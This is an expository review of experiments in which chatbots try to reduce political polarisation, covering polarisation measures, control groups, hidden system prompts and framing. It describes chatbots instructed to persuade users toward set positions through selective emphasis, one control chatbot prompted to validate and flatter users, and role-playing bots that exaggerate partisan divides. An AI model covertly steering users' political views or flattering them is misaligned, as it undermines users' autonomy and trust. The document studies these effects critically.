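# Using conversational AI to reduce polarised disagreement, and the risks of framing by automated systems

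## Kinds of polarisation and how they are measured

Political polarisation is the division of a population into camps that hold distant opinions, dislike each other, or both. In recent years researchers have tested whether chatbots can narrow that division. These programs hold written conversations using a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Some argue for a moderate position, some speak as a supporter of the other party, some question the user, and some mediate between two people. Most of the experiments are short, run online and recruit US adults, so the measures described here come mainly from a country with two large parties.

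Whether a chatbot reduces polarisation depends on which kind its designers meant. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews about a dozen senses of the word, of which three matter here. Issue polarisation is how extreme people's positions are on a policy question, or how far apart two groups' positions are. Affective polarisation is how much warmer people feel toward their own political side than toward the other. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the two sides are, which is often further than they really are.

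These can move separately. Two neighbours may disagree about abortion as sharply as ever and still come to like each other. Weintraub (2026), in *Beyond Affective Polarization*, builds this into a framework: affective depolarisation can take the form of less hostility, more warmth, better relations in practice or a weaker sense of divided identity, and none of these presumes agreement about policy. (Whether less polarisation is always a good thing is a separate dispute.)

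### Feelings toward the parties

The standard measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate how warmly they feel toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers usually subtract a person's rating of the opposing party, or out-party, from their rating of their own party. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) applies this method to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The average gap rose from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020. It widened because Americans came to dislike the other party more, not because they felt warmer toward their own. The share who rated the other party zero rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020.

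The gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the out-party can shrink for different reasons. If someone rates their own party 75 and the out-party 25, the gap is 50. It falls to 45 if a conversation raises their out-party rating to 30, but also if it lowers their own-party rating to 70. Most people would call the first change depolarisation, while the second is disappointment with one's own party. Something like both happened after the 2024 US election. *Election 2024 Report* presents a survey analysis in which Democrats felt about 5% colder toward fellow Democrats, while Republicans felt about 5% warmer toward Democrats. Readers cannot distinguish these changes when an experiment reports only the gap, so it helps to look for the out-party rating on its own.

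The thermometer has other weaknesses. Druckman and Levendusky found that people asked about "the other party" think more of its politicians than its voters, and dislike the politicians more. A chatbot could therefore improve someone's view of ordinary opponents while barely changing their rating of the party. Giving a low rating has no consequences for the respondent, so a zero need not mean that the person would treat an opponent badly. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the political scientist Morris Fiorina mocks scholars' alarm about partisan hatred by pretending to be surprised that so many voters dare to go out on election day. Answers also depend on whether an interviewer is present. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, reports that the average rating of the opposite party in interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, and that people who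 filled in the survey by themselves gave ratings roughly 6 to 8 points lower still. This gap between survey methods is larger than the effect of most treatments described below.

### Positions, and beliefs about positions

Researchers commonly measure issue polarisation by how far each person's answer is from the midpoint of the scale, which captures extremity. Another common measure is the gap between the average answers of two groups.

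Political parties can move further apart without anyone becoming more extreme, if liberals and conservatives gather in separate parties. Political scientists call this sorting. For example, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), if two parties each have one member at 10 and one at 90, both parties average 50 and the gap between them is zero. If both people at 10 are Democrats and both people at 90 are Republicans, the gap is 80, although everyone is still 40 points from the midpoint. Lelkes (2016), in *Mass Polarization*, found a similar pattern in four decades of American survey data. The public as a whole had not split into two ideological groups, but Democrats and Republicans had come to have less in common.

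The two scores can move in opposite directions. A Democrat at 40 and a Republican at 60 are 20 points apart and each 10 points from the midpoint. A chatbot that persuaded both to move to 10 would close the gap but quadruple each person's distance from the midpoint. A shift in average opinion also doesn't show whether the parties have moved closer together. Dolan (2026), in *As America shifted left under Trump, emotional hostility widened the partisan gap*, reports a study of Donald Trump's first presidency in which American opinion moved left overall while the parties moved further apart on key issues. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Democrats moved from 40 to 20 and Republicans from 60 to 50, the gap would widen by ten points even though Republicans had reached the midpoint.

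Researchers measure perceived polarisation by asking people where they think the average Democrat and the average Republican stand, then comparing the guesses with what Democrats and Republicans say about themselves. Someone who places the parties at 15 and 85 perceives a gap of 70. If the true averages are 35 and 65, the real gap is 30, and the person has overestimated it by 40. Lelkes made a version of this comparison using the overlap between the two parties' distributions of opinion, and found that Americans' overestimate of division had not grown, because perceived and real division between partisans had both increased.

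People also misjudge how the other side feels about them. *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 2,700 Americans in which both Democrats and Republicans badly overestimated how much their opponents despised them. A chatbot could correct this error without arguing about policy.

### How the experiments work

An experiment on conversations between humans illustrates most of the methods used in this research. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired strangers from opposing parties for video calls of about twelve minutes. In their first study, with 478 people, every pair talked about what a perfect day would look like. They randomly chose which pairs would learn beforehand that they supported different parties. The other pairs had the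 conversation without this information. This was the control condition, which is whatever the comparison group does in place of the treatment.

The meaning of a result depends on the control group. If Santoro and Broockman had compared their treatment group with people who talked to nobody, they could not have separated the effect of meeting an opponent from that of a pleasant chat. Similarly, in any chatbot study, people who discussed politics with an AI system may differ from people who did nothing simply because they spent ten minutes being listened to.

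Those who knew they were talking to an opponent rated the out-party's voters 9 degrees warmer afterwards than the control group did. Santoro and Broockman also express this as an effect size of d = 0.34, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the scores. This allows comparison between studies that use different scales. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Warmth toward people's own party did not change, so the gap narrowed as one would hope, through greater warmth toward the other side. Three months later the effect had disappeared.

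Their second study, with 338 people, varied the topic. Talking about a perfect day again raised warmth toward opponents (d = 0.41). Other pairs explained either what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about the opposing one. Neither conversation had a significant effect on warmth, and people in the pairs who praised their own parties felt less listened to than the control group did. The groups were small, and the political topics differed from the perfect day in two ways at once, since they both invited disagreement and reminded people of party membership. Still, the difference between the shared-experience conversation and the political ones was statistically significant. A chatbot that debates policy more closely resembles the political conversations, which did not significantly raise warmth.

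Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data, so that nobody can search through twenty outcomes afterwards and present only the one that worked. Tyler and Iyengar, for example, suspected that long political surveys make people more hostile by reminding them of their party, and they preregistered a test. Before completing the thermometer, half of the 1,000 participants answered about forty political questions and the other half answered questions about consumer products. The political questions did not widen the gap. Because the plan was public, readers can trust that this null result was not picked from among many analyses.

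The other concern is that participants give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who watches a film about friendly political opponents and is immediately asked how warmly they feel toward those opponents can guess the study's purpose. A control group does not remove this problem, because its members saw no such film and have nothing to guess from. Researchers can reduce it by disguising the purpose, by asking again weeks later in a separate survey, or by measuring choices that cost participants money.

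### What works without AI

For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) invited ideas from academics and activists. They received 252 and, with the help of an expert panel, chose 25 to test on 32,059 American partisans. A megastudy tests many treatments at once on the same population with the same measures. Participants then rated the out-party on a thermometer and divided 50 cents between themselves and a stranger who supported it. The main measure of animosity averaged these two results.

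Of the 25 treatments, 23 significantly reduced animosity. *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the study, describes a forecasting contest in which academics and practitioners expected about half to work. The average reduction was 5.0 points on a 100-point scale, a d of about 0.24 given the control group's standard deviation of 20.5. The best treatment, a video of people bonding across political disagreements, reduced animosity by 10.5 points. People also gave opponents 2.2 cents more on average, up from 17.6. The treatments that changed thermometer ratings most also tended to change giving most, which suggests that people were not just saying they felt warmer, though a participant eager to please could also have given away more of the 50 cents.

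One of the 25 treatments was a chatbot that asked people to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood on various issues, then told them how far apart the two groups really were. Animosity fell by 3.3 points, less than with the average treatment, so correcting perceived polarisation reduced affective polarisation only a little. Lower animosity did not reliably bring other benefits. Three of the treatments that reduced it increased support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election.

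About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues resurveyed people from ten of the more effective treatments. Six of the treatments still significantly reduced animosity, and the effects had shrunk on average to 32% of their original size.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies, found a similar initial effect that was less lasting. The average shift was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and it decayed within two weeks. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), an account from Westwood's university, adds that three quarters of the improvement had gone after one week. Holliday and colleagues also ran two large experiments. One, with 3,500 people, gave several treatments in a single sitting; the other, with more than 5,000, repeated a treatment later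 as a booster. Neither produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects.

By contrast, Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*, found that three brief treatments over a week reduced animosity for at least a month, including toward an out-party member whom the participant knew personally and had named beforehand. The choice and spacing of treatments may explain why the results differ, but nobody has shown that they do. As a practical benchmark, a chatbot that lowers animosity by 5 points straight after the conversation has matched the average short video or text. A reduction of 10 points would match the best of them, and an effect still visible after a month would be unusual.

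### Instructions and framing

The chatbot in such an experiment has a system prompt, text that whoever deploys the model places ahead of the user's first message, normally out of the user's sight. A language model writes its reply a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it, including this prompt. Developers also train models to follow the system prompt, so a few sentences can set the topic, the manner, the political identity the chatbot assumes and its target position, the opinion toward which it should move the user. An experimenter might use one prompt to have a model discuss immigration and look for experiences the user shares with people in the other party, and another to have the same model persuade the user to support a particular quota. Both users would see the same chat window and a courteous correspondent. Experimenters can randomly assign people to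 different prompts and keep everything else the same. But a prompt only makes some replies more likely, so two people given the same prompt will have different conversations, and the model sometimes departs from its instructions.

Much of what a prompt can change is framing, which means influencing how people understand something through selection, emphasis, order or wording, even when every statement is true. One form of framing puts the same fact in different words. For example, a chatbot can say that a training programme finds jobs for 90% of its trainees or that it fails to find them for 10%, and a reader who notices can work out either figure from the other. The second form emphasises some facts over others. A chatbot asked about a higher minimum wage might dwell on a cleaner whose pay went up or on a café that cut its opening hours. Both stories may be accurate, but a reader cannot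 work out one from the other. Someone checking the answer sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong, because the influence lies in what the chatbot left out.

Several treatments in the megastudy relied on this kind of emphasis. One text told participants that the news media profit from division and that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of it, and animosity fell by 10.2 points. Scholars disagree about when such emphasis becomes manipulation. Voelkel and colleagues caution that people also encounter competing frames outside a survey, which can weaken the effect. Their text was the same for every participant, and anyone could read it and object. A chatbot's emphasis can vary between conversations, so a critic would need the system prompt and a large sample of transcripts to determine its overall slant.

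## Chatbots that argue users toward the middle

The most direct way for a chatbot to reduce issue polarisation is to argue that the user should take a more moderate position. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested this in two preregistered experiments with US adults. The first found a fairly large effect, though how large depends on how suitable one considers the control group as a comparison.

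### The midpoint as a target

In December 2024 Walter asked people what the next US administration should do about aid to Ukraine. The seven answers ran from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep the current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter excluded anyone who chose 4 because they were already at the midpoint. The other 811 people had six minutes to talk with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. For about half of them, the system prompt set 4 as the target position and included fallbacks, such as trying to move someone from 7 to 6 if they would not accept 4.

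The prompt supplied two lists of fact-checked arguments, one for each direction. The chatbot could tell someone who wanted to cut aid that it came to about 0.35% of a year's US economic output, and someone who wanted to increase it that the US had already provided about $175 billion. The figures cover somewhat different periods and kinds of aid, and both may well be accurate, but the first makes the sum sound small and the second makes it sound enormous. The chatbot's instructions were to make clear that it thought the moderate position was best, and to be so likeable that the user would want to keep talking.

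Most of the 393 people who talked to the depolarising chatbot (62%) gave the same answer afterwards, while 33% moved closer to the midpoint and 5% moved further away. In the control group, 84% gave the same answer, 9% moved closer and 7% moved away. On average, the depolarising chatbot left people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control chatbot did (d = 0.42). Roughly one person in four accounts for this difference. They usually moved by a single step, although a few people at both ends of the scale moved by three.

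Walter's abstract describes this as a reduction of 20 percentage points, without explaining what the percentage is of. It most likely means that people's average distance from the midpoint fell by about a fifth. Everyone began one, two or three points away, so if the average was near 2, a fall of 0.39 is about 20%. That would be a relative change, which is normally given in per cent. The number may instead come from the share of people who kept their original answer, which was about 22 percentage points lower than in the control group. It cannot be a share of the scale, because 0.39 is only 6.5% of the distance from 1 to 7.

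The gap between liberals' and conservatives' average answers fell 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, while in the control group it hardly changed (1.80 to 1.84). If the two groups had started on opposite sides of the midpoint and each moved 0.39 points toward it, the gap would have closed by almost 0.8. It closed by much less because some people started on the other group's side. Liberals averaged 4.70 before the conversation, and since nobody started at 4, an average below 5 means that some of them wanted less aid. The chatbot moved those liberals up toward 4, which took them further from the average conservative.

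About a month later Walter surveyed the participants again, under another researcher's name, with a new layout and unrelated questions mixed in. The disguise was meant to guard against demand effects, because the chatbot had told people which answer it favoured. Seventy per cent responded, and the difference between the groups was still statistically significant. Those who responded had shown almost the same effect in December as the full sample, so selective dropout probably does not explain the result. The effect on behaviour is less clear. Participants could open a newspaper article about the war or copy a ready-made message to their representative in Congress, but too few did either to detect a difference between the groups.

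The choice of 4 as the depolarised answer needs some defence. In a draft from September 2025, Walter calls it a "debatable design choice" and contrasts it with research on conspiracy theories, where scientific consensus supplies a right answer. The draft justifies the midpoint on the grounds that people tend to favour the status quo and that 4 would have been the most popular answer if people who chose it had stayed in the study. These reasons suit the Ukraine experiment, where the midpoint was the status quo, better than the second experiment, on immigration. Participants in the second experiment said how far they agreed that the US should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year, and the midpoint was "in between". Someone content with current immigration would presumably disagree with that statement, so the chatbot would have argued them away from the status quo and toward a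 cut. Whether any midpoint can be neutral is partly an ethical question, but it also depends on how the researcher words the scale.

### What the control group was doing

The control group also talked to GPT-4o about Ukraine. Walter calls this chatbot neutral, but its system prompt set the goal of making participants "feel validated in their opinions" and leave more confident in them. It was supposed to offer facts supporting whatever the user already believed and avoid questions that might raise doubts.

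Walter had a good reason for having the control group discuss Ukraine, because it separates the effect of the chatbot's arguments from that of simply thinking about the war. But the control chatbot also validated users' views, which a conversation about Ukraine doesn't require. The 0.39 points is therefore the difference between a chatbot that pulled people toward the middle and one meant to keep their views where they were. This would exaggerate the benefit of the depolarising chatbot if the validating one made people more extreme, or stopped them from drifting toward the middle as they would have done anyway.

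There is little sign that validation made people more extreme, since slightly more of the control group moved inward than outward. It is harder to rule out that validation suppressed a drift toward the middle. People answer survey questions somewhat erratically, so someone whose considered view is close to 4 may tick 3 one time and 4 the next. After excluding everyone who ticked 4 the first time, a researcher should expect some of the others to tick it the second time, even if nobody has talked to them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

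Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* included a control group that can reveal such drift. Across two experiments, 1,035 US adults gave their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy on 11-point scales. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then argued against each person's most extreme view. The control group instead had a pleasant chat with the same model about firefighters.

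In the first experiment, distance from the midpoint, which could range from 0 to 5, fell by an average of 0.55 points across all the groups, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The published statistics imply that the people who talked about firefighters moved inward by at least a third of a point. A chat about firefighters is unlikely to have changed anyone's mind about the budget deficit. The shift more likely occurred because Hruschka and Appel selected each person's most extreme answer, and some of those answers were extreme partly by chance.

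Walter excluded only participants at the midpoint, a less severe selection, so there was probably less drift. Still, if the validating chatbot cancelled that drift, the 0.39 points include some movement that would have happened without any argument. Pooling both experiments, Hruschka and Appel found that arguing reduced extremity by d = 0.27 or 0.28 relative to their firefighter group, depending on the chatbot's manner. That is smaller than Walter's 0.42, which is consistent with the validating control having inflated Walter's estimate. But the studies also differ in topics, models and scales, so the comparison is weak evidence.

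The validating chatbot makes some of Walter's secondary results harder to interpret. After the conversation, people who had talked to the depolarising chatbot were slightly less certain of their opinions than the control group. But the control chatbot had instructions to raise people's confidence, which could explain the entire difference. People also enjoyed and trusted the depolarising chatbot less, but this isn't very informative because the control chatbot was, in effect, flattering its users.

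### Whether conversation adds anything

A page of text costs less than a chatbot, and anyone can inspect it. In August 2025, Walter compared text, a chatbot and human persuaders in an experiment on immigration with 838 people. All three treatments drew on the same ten arguments. Some participants talked to GPT-4o, which again tried to bring them to the midpoint. Others chatted with a person from the opposite side of the issue, who would earn a $1 bonus for changing the participant's answer and was told not to lie and not to reveal this goal. The rest read the arguments as plain text. The table shows the average change within each group.

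| Change after treatment | Chatbot | Human persuader | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the midpoint (7-point scale) | −0.14* | −0.10 | −0.24* |
| Warmth toward people who disagree (0–100) | +2.5 | −2.7 | +0.7 |
| Belief that they share one's moral values (0–100) | +2.9* | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| Understanding of the opposing opinion (0–100) | −2.7 | −4.6* | −3.8* |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant change within the group.*

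The text produced the largest movement toward the midpoint, but when Walter compared how far from the midpoint each group ended up, no difference was statistically significant. Walter concludes in the abstract that all three treatments reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, but the data support a weaker claim. The change among people who talked to a human could easily be chance. The experiment had no untreated group, so some or all of the movement in the other two groups could be drift. The design therefore allows a comparison between treatments but can't show that any of them worked. As a share of the largest possible distance from the midpoint, the chatbot's 0.14 points is less than the movement among the people who talked about firefighters, although those people had been selected for more extreme answers.

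Some of the fall in warmth after talking to a human may also be initial warmth wearing off. People in that group knew in advance that they would meet another participant, and before the conversation they already rated people who disagreed with them at 57 degrees, against 48 in the other groups, perhaps because they were preparing to be polite. A fall from this higher starting point would make the chatbot look better than it should in any comparison.

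People enjoyed the chatbot more than either alternative and felt that it addressed their individual concerns better, but they moved no further toward the midpoint. A typical AI conversation contained five arguments, compared with three in a typical human one. In AI conversations, each additional argument was associated with less movement toward the midpoint, which Walter interprets as a harmful effect of arguing too much. It is equally possible that stubborn users drew more arguments out of the chatbot. Because the number of arguments was not randomly varied, the data don't show which explanation is correct.

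Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, provide a stronger test of whether conversation helps. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one with 1,819 people on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, argued against each person's existing position in one of four ways:

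- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it added no arguments of its own and instead helped people find reasons in their own experience

The control groups read a message about board games or chatted about them.

Attitudes shifted by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the possible range, except that the motivational interview did not significantly change attitudes toward immigration. The generic message, which took as little as a few seconds to read, did about as well as anything else, and the motivational interview was often the weakest treatment. Argyle and colleagues had expected tailored messages to work better than the generic one, and conversations to work better than both. The experiments were large enough to detect differences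 of around two points between treatments, so any advantage from tailoring or conversation was probably smaller than that.

This agrees with Walter's finding that text performed at least as well as the chatbot. Both studies used short exchanges with models released by mid-2024, and a stronger model might use dialogue more effectively. But this evidence gives no clear reason to prefer a chatbot to a well-written paragraph as a brief intervention to moderate opinions.

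Argyle and colleagues measured attitude change in the direction the model argued, which was not always toward the middle. More than a quarter of their participants began with neutral views. On education, the model argued for a randomly chosen side with these participants. On immigration, because of a programming error, all of them received arguments for admitting more immigrants. Persuading someone who starts at the midpoint makes their view more extreme. Participants did become more moderate on average, but only because most began on one side and heard arguments for the other.

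### Agreement without warmth

Most of the evidence here suggests that bringing people's opinions closer together does not make them like their opponents more, as it should if they dislike them for their beliefs. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect, an attitude they call democratic reciprocity. On immigration, no treatment significantly increased it, although most of the treatments changed opinions. It rose only after the two kinds of conversation about education, many of which included arguments from the chatbot for tolerating diverse views. These participants may have become more tolerant because of those arguments rather than because they had moved closer to their opponents on the issue.

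Walter's Ukraine experiment gave a similar result. The groups did not differ in how warmly they felt toward people with very different opinions, or in how far they thought such people shared their moral values. People who had talked to the depolarising chatbot did report a better understanding of their opponents than the control group did. However, this comparison used only the answers given after the conversation, and the treatment group had started about 2.5 points higher on the 100-point understanding scale and nearly 3 points lower on warmth. Chance differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the gain in understanding, and may also have hidden a small gain in warmth.

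Hruschka and Appel found that the chatbot's manner affected participants' feelings but made no detectable difference to their opinions. One version argued bluntly. Another used conversational receptiveness, which means hedging one's claims, acknowledging the other person's view and avoiding flat contradiction. A third did the same and also practised active listening, mainly by ending each message with a question. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and they rated their warmth toward a person who would disagree with them on the issue, rather than toward the out-party.

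The blunt chatbot and the listening chatbot reduced extremity by almost the same amount relative to the firefighter chat (d = 0.28 and d = 0.27). This result depends on pooling, since the groups did not differ significantly in the first experiment alone. But people who had talked to the listening chatbot felt warmer toward opponents on the thermometer than the firefighter group (d = 0.23) or the blunt chatbot group (d = 0.55). These differences imply that the blunt chatbot left people colder toward their opponents than the firefighter chat did.

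Receptiveness without the added questions achieved less. Hruschka and Appel tested it only in their first experiment, where it had no significant effect on extremity. Thermometer ratings were practically the same as after the firefighter chat (d = −0.01), and the difference in how participants rated opponents on traits such as selfishness and intelligence was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.21). Thermometer ratings were warmer after the receptive chatbot than after the blunt one (d = 0.55). Polite disagreement thus seems to have avoided the harm done by blunt disagreement without creating goodwill. The experiments do not establish that the questions explain the listening chatbot's better results, because the two courteous versions did not differ in the first experiment and the second did not include the plainer one.

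Users of the listening chatbot wrote more receptively themselves and were more willing to talk to a human opponent than users of the blunt one (d = 0.29). But when Hruschka and Appel asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different subject, they wrote no more receptively than anyone else. All of these measurements came straight after the conversation. Most gains in warmth fade quickly, so an effect of d = 0.23 might not last long.

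### A target on one side

These methods can also be used to move users toward one side of an issue. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, used GPT-4o to increase support for transgender rights, whatever the user's starting point. They modelled the conversations on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers hold long, non-judgemental conversations with voters and invite them to reflect on their own experiences. Deep canvassing has had lasting effects in earlier field experiments, but it takes a lot of volunteers' time.

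In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 2,877 US adults to a conversation of about six exchanges or to no conversation. Everyone first completed a questionnaire that scores people on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The chatbot then framed its case around the concern that mattered most to the user. Someone who scored highest on care, for example, might hear about preventing harm. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, but much of the increase had gone a week later.

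The control group did nothing, so the estimate includes any effect of simply having a conversation. Crabtree and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to compare the chatbot conversation with the usual alternative, which is no conversation. But it also led to uneven dropout, with about 12% of the people assigned to the chatbot leaving, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people most hostile to transgender rights were the most likely to leave, those who remained would look more supportive even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers reweighted the data to correct for this and got consistent results. Reweighting can adjust for the answers people gave before the conversation, but not for traits the survey didn't measure, such as a short temper.

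The experiment also doesn't show whether matching the user's values helped. Crabtree and colleagues say in their abstract that it played a key role, based on an analysis in which closer matches went with larger changes. But no group talked to a chatbot that made a generic case, so the correlation may have arisen because people who were easier to persuade were also easier to match. Argyle and colleagues did vary tailoring at random and found little benefit, but they tailored to people's background and political views, not their moral concerns.

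In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a more demanding control, a conversation about smartphones with the same structure. Among 1,108 US adults, the conversation about immigrants reduced prejudice by d = 0.12 and increased support for pro-immigration policies by d = 0.14. The effects were small, but five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still about 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale.

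Both experiments were designed to change attitudes toward a group of people. Reducing prejudice is a different goal from reducing polarisation, and may be worthwhile whether or not it does both. If a chatbot moves an opponent of transgender rights from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale and a supporter from 80 to 90, support has risen by ten points, but the gap between them is unchanged and the supporter is more extreme than before. Crabtree and colleagues defend persuasion that promotes inclusion as a legitimate democratic good. That defence supports their particular goal, and people who reject the goal will not accept it as an argument for depolarisation.

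It is unclear how these conversations change attitudes. In Walter's immigration experiment, people who said they had learned something new moved further toward the midpoint. But Costello and colleagues found that purely informational exchanges did not predict attitude change. The best predictor was a sequence in which the chatbot asked about the user's experience with immigrants, the user said they had none, and the chatbot told a specific immigrant's story. Neither experiment randomly assigned people to facts or stories, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

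## Chatbots that speak as a member of the other party

The persuading chatbots mostly shifted people's opinions without making people like their opponents more. In another design, meant to reduce the dislike, the chatbot speaks as a supporter of the party the user opposes, and the user tries to find out how such a person thinks.

This approach is based on contact theory, a long-standing idea in social psychology that meeting members of a disliked group under reasonably good conditions reduces prejudice against it. But political opponents can be hard to bring together. Smartphone location data show that Americans' Thanksgiving dinners end earlier when the guests support different parties, and in experiments both liberals and conservatives have given up money to avoid hearing the other side's opinions. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan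 Animosity*, cite both findings as reasons to let a language model stand in for the opponent. They tested this "synthetic contact" in five preregistered experiments with 3,960 US partisans.

### Willingness to talk

Lira Luttges and colleagues first measured how unpleasant people expect such a conversation to be. They gave 608 partisans a series of choices between a three-minute text chat about immigration with someone from the other party and writing about their own death for a given number of minutes. A program adjusted the writing time after each choice until it found the length that the participant considered as bad as the chat. Participants had to carry out their final choice, so exaggerating could leave them with the task they liked less. Some expected to chat with a human and others with a chatbot representing a typical opponent.

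On average, people treated chatting with a human as equivalent to 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, and chatting with a bot as equivalent to 5.06 (d = 0.34). The researchers conclude that an AI partner halves the aversion, but the medians were much closer, at 3.38 minutes for the human and 3.00 for the bot. The typical participant found three minutes with an opponent about as bad as three minutes of thinking about death, whether or not the opponent was human. A minority who were strongly averse to chatting with a human produced most of the difference between the averages. They may be the most important people for a depolarising chatbot to reach, although the bot's advantage was no larger among strong partisans than among weak ones.

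Some participants went on to talk to a real opponent, and none of them swore at or insulted their partner. In one exchange the researchers reproduce, a Democrat and a Republican agreed that people should immigrate legally and that this is harder than it sounds, and each then admitted to doubts about their own party. The researchers do not report how warmly these participants felt afterwards, so none of the five experiments compares the effect of talking to a bot with that of talking to a person.

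### A distorted portrait that still taught something

In the second experiment, 500 partisans spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy. The researchers used a short system prompt to instruct GPT-4o to answer honestly as an American consumer who identified with the other party, but they didn't script its positions. Before and after the conversation, participants estimated how a typical member of the other party would respond to six statements about green consumption, such as "I am concerned about wasting the resources of our planet", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers also collected the participants' own answers and the chatbots' answers.

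| Average answer, 1 to 5 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| What real members answered | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| What the chatbot playing a member answered | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| What their opponents guessed beforehand | 2.16 | 3.96 |

Democrats thought the average Republican disagreed with these statements, when the average Republican mildly agreed. The Republican chatbot was wrong in the same direction, 0.64 points below real Republicans. But the Democrats' average guess was 1.57 points too low, so a Democrat who started there and adopted the chatbot's position would have removed more than half of the error. In practice the average Democrat's error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 points. (It starts above 1.57 because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low in the average guess, but not in the average error.)

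The Republicans' result is more surprising. Their average error fell from 0.70 to 0.54 points, even though the Democratic chatbot was 0.43 points too high and their average guess about Democrats had been only 0.19 points too low. Individual Republicans had guessed well above or well below the truth, and these errors again partly cancelled out in the average. Someone who is 0.70 points off can still learn from a chatbot that is 0.43 points off.

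Whether a caricature misleads depends on where the user starts. People whose belief is even more extreme than the caricature become more accurate by moving toward it. People whose belief lies between the caricature and the truth become less accurate if they move toward it at all. For example, a Democrat who guessed 3.4 for Republicans was only 0.33 points off, and the chatbot would have pulled them toward its 3.08 and away from the true 3.73. If Democrats' guesses followed a bell curve, about one in eight fell between those two figures. When the truth lies between the user's belief and the caricature, a small move helps but a large one overshoots. A Republican who began at the average guess of 3.96 would become more accurate by moving up to about 60% of the way to the Democratic chatbot's 4.58, and less accurate by moving further. The same caricature would therefore do more harm if users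 were better informed or the chatbot were more persuasive.

The two chatbots exaggerated the division between the parties. They were 1.49 points apart, about three and a half times the 0.42-point gap between real Democrats and Republicans.

Newer models have a similar fault. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and asked them the same questions. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, and simulated members of the same party differed from each other less than real members do. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol produced the widest gap and less than half of the real variation within parties, though it was tested on only one of the three surveys. *Large language models that replace human participants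 can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) had already made this criticism of how models portray identity groups in general.

Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest calibrating their chatbots against survey data, which would fix part of the problem. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match each party's real ones, the adjustment necessarily removed the excess gap, but the simulated people still combined their opinions too predictably, whereas real Republicans often depart from the party line on some issue. Telling the models that people hold mixed views made the simulated partisans less uniform, but mainly by making their answers more random, so that they contradicted themselves when asked twice.

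The accuracy figures also have limits. The "real Republicans" were 252 people from an online panel. The six statements concern consumer habits, whereas the conversations were about policy. A Republican who hates waste may still oppose a carbon tax, so a Democrat who learns that Republicans hate waste could underestimate the disagreement over the tax. The chatbot's questionnaire answers may also differ from what it told users. When the researchers coded the chatbots' messages, only 1.5% confirmed a stereotype about the party. A chatbot that answered the survey as a fairly stereotypical Republican may therefore have come across in conversation as an unusually agreeable one.

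### Warmth toward the other party

People in the second experiment rated the other party 4.3 points warmer after the conversation (d = 0.37) and their own party about one point cooler. There was no control group, and a demand effect could explain some of the rise. Democrats whose estimates improved more also warmed more toward the other party. Republicans warmed by about 3.5 points, but this was unrelated to how much their estimates improved, so corrected beliefs cannot be the whole explanation.

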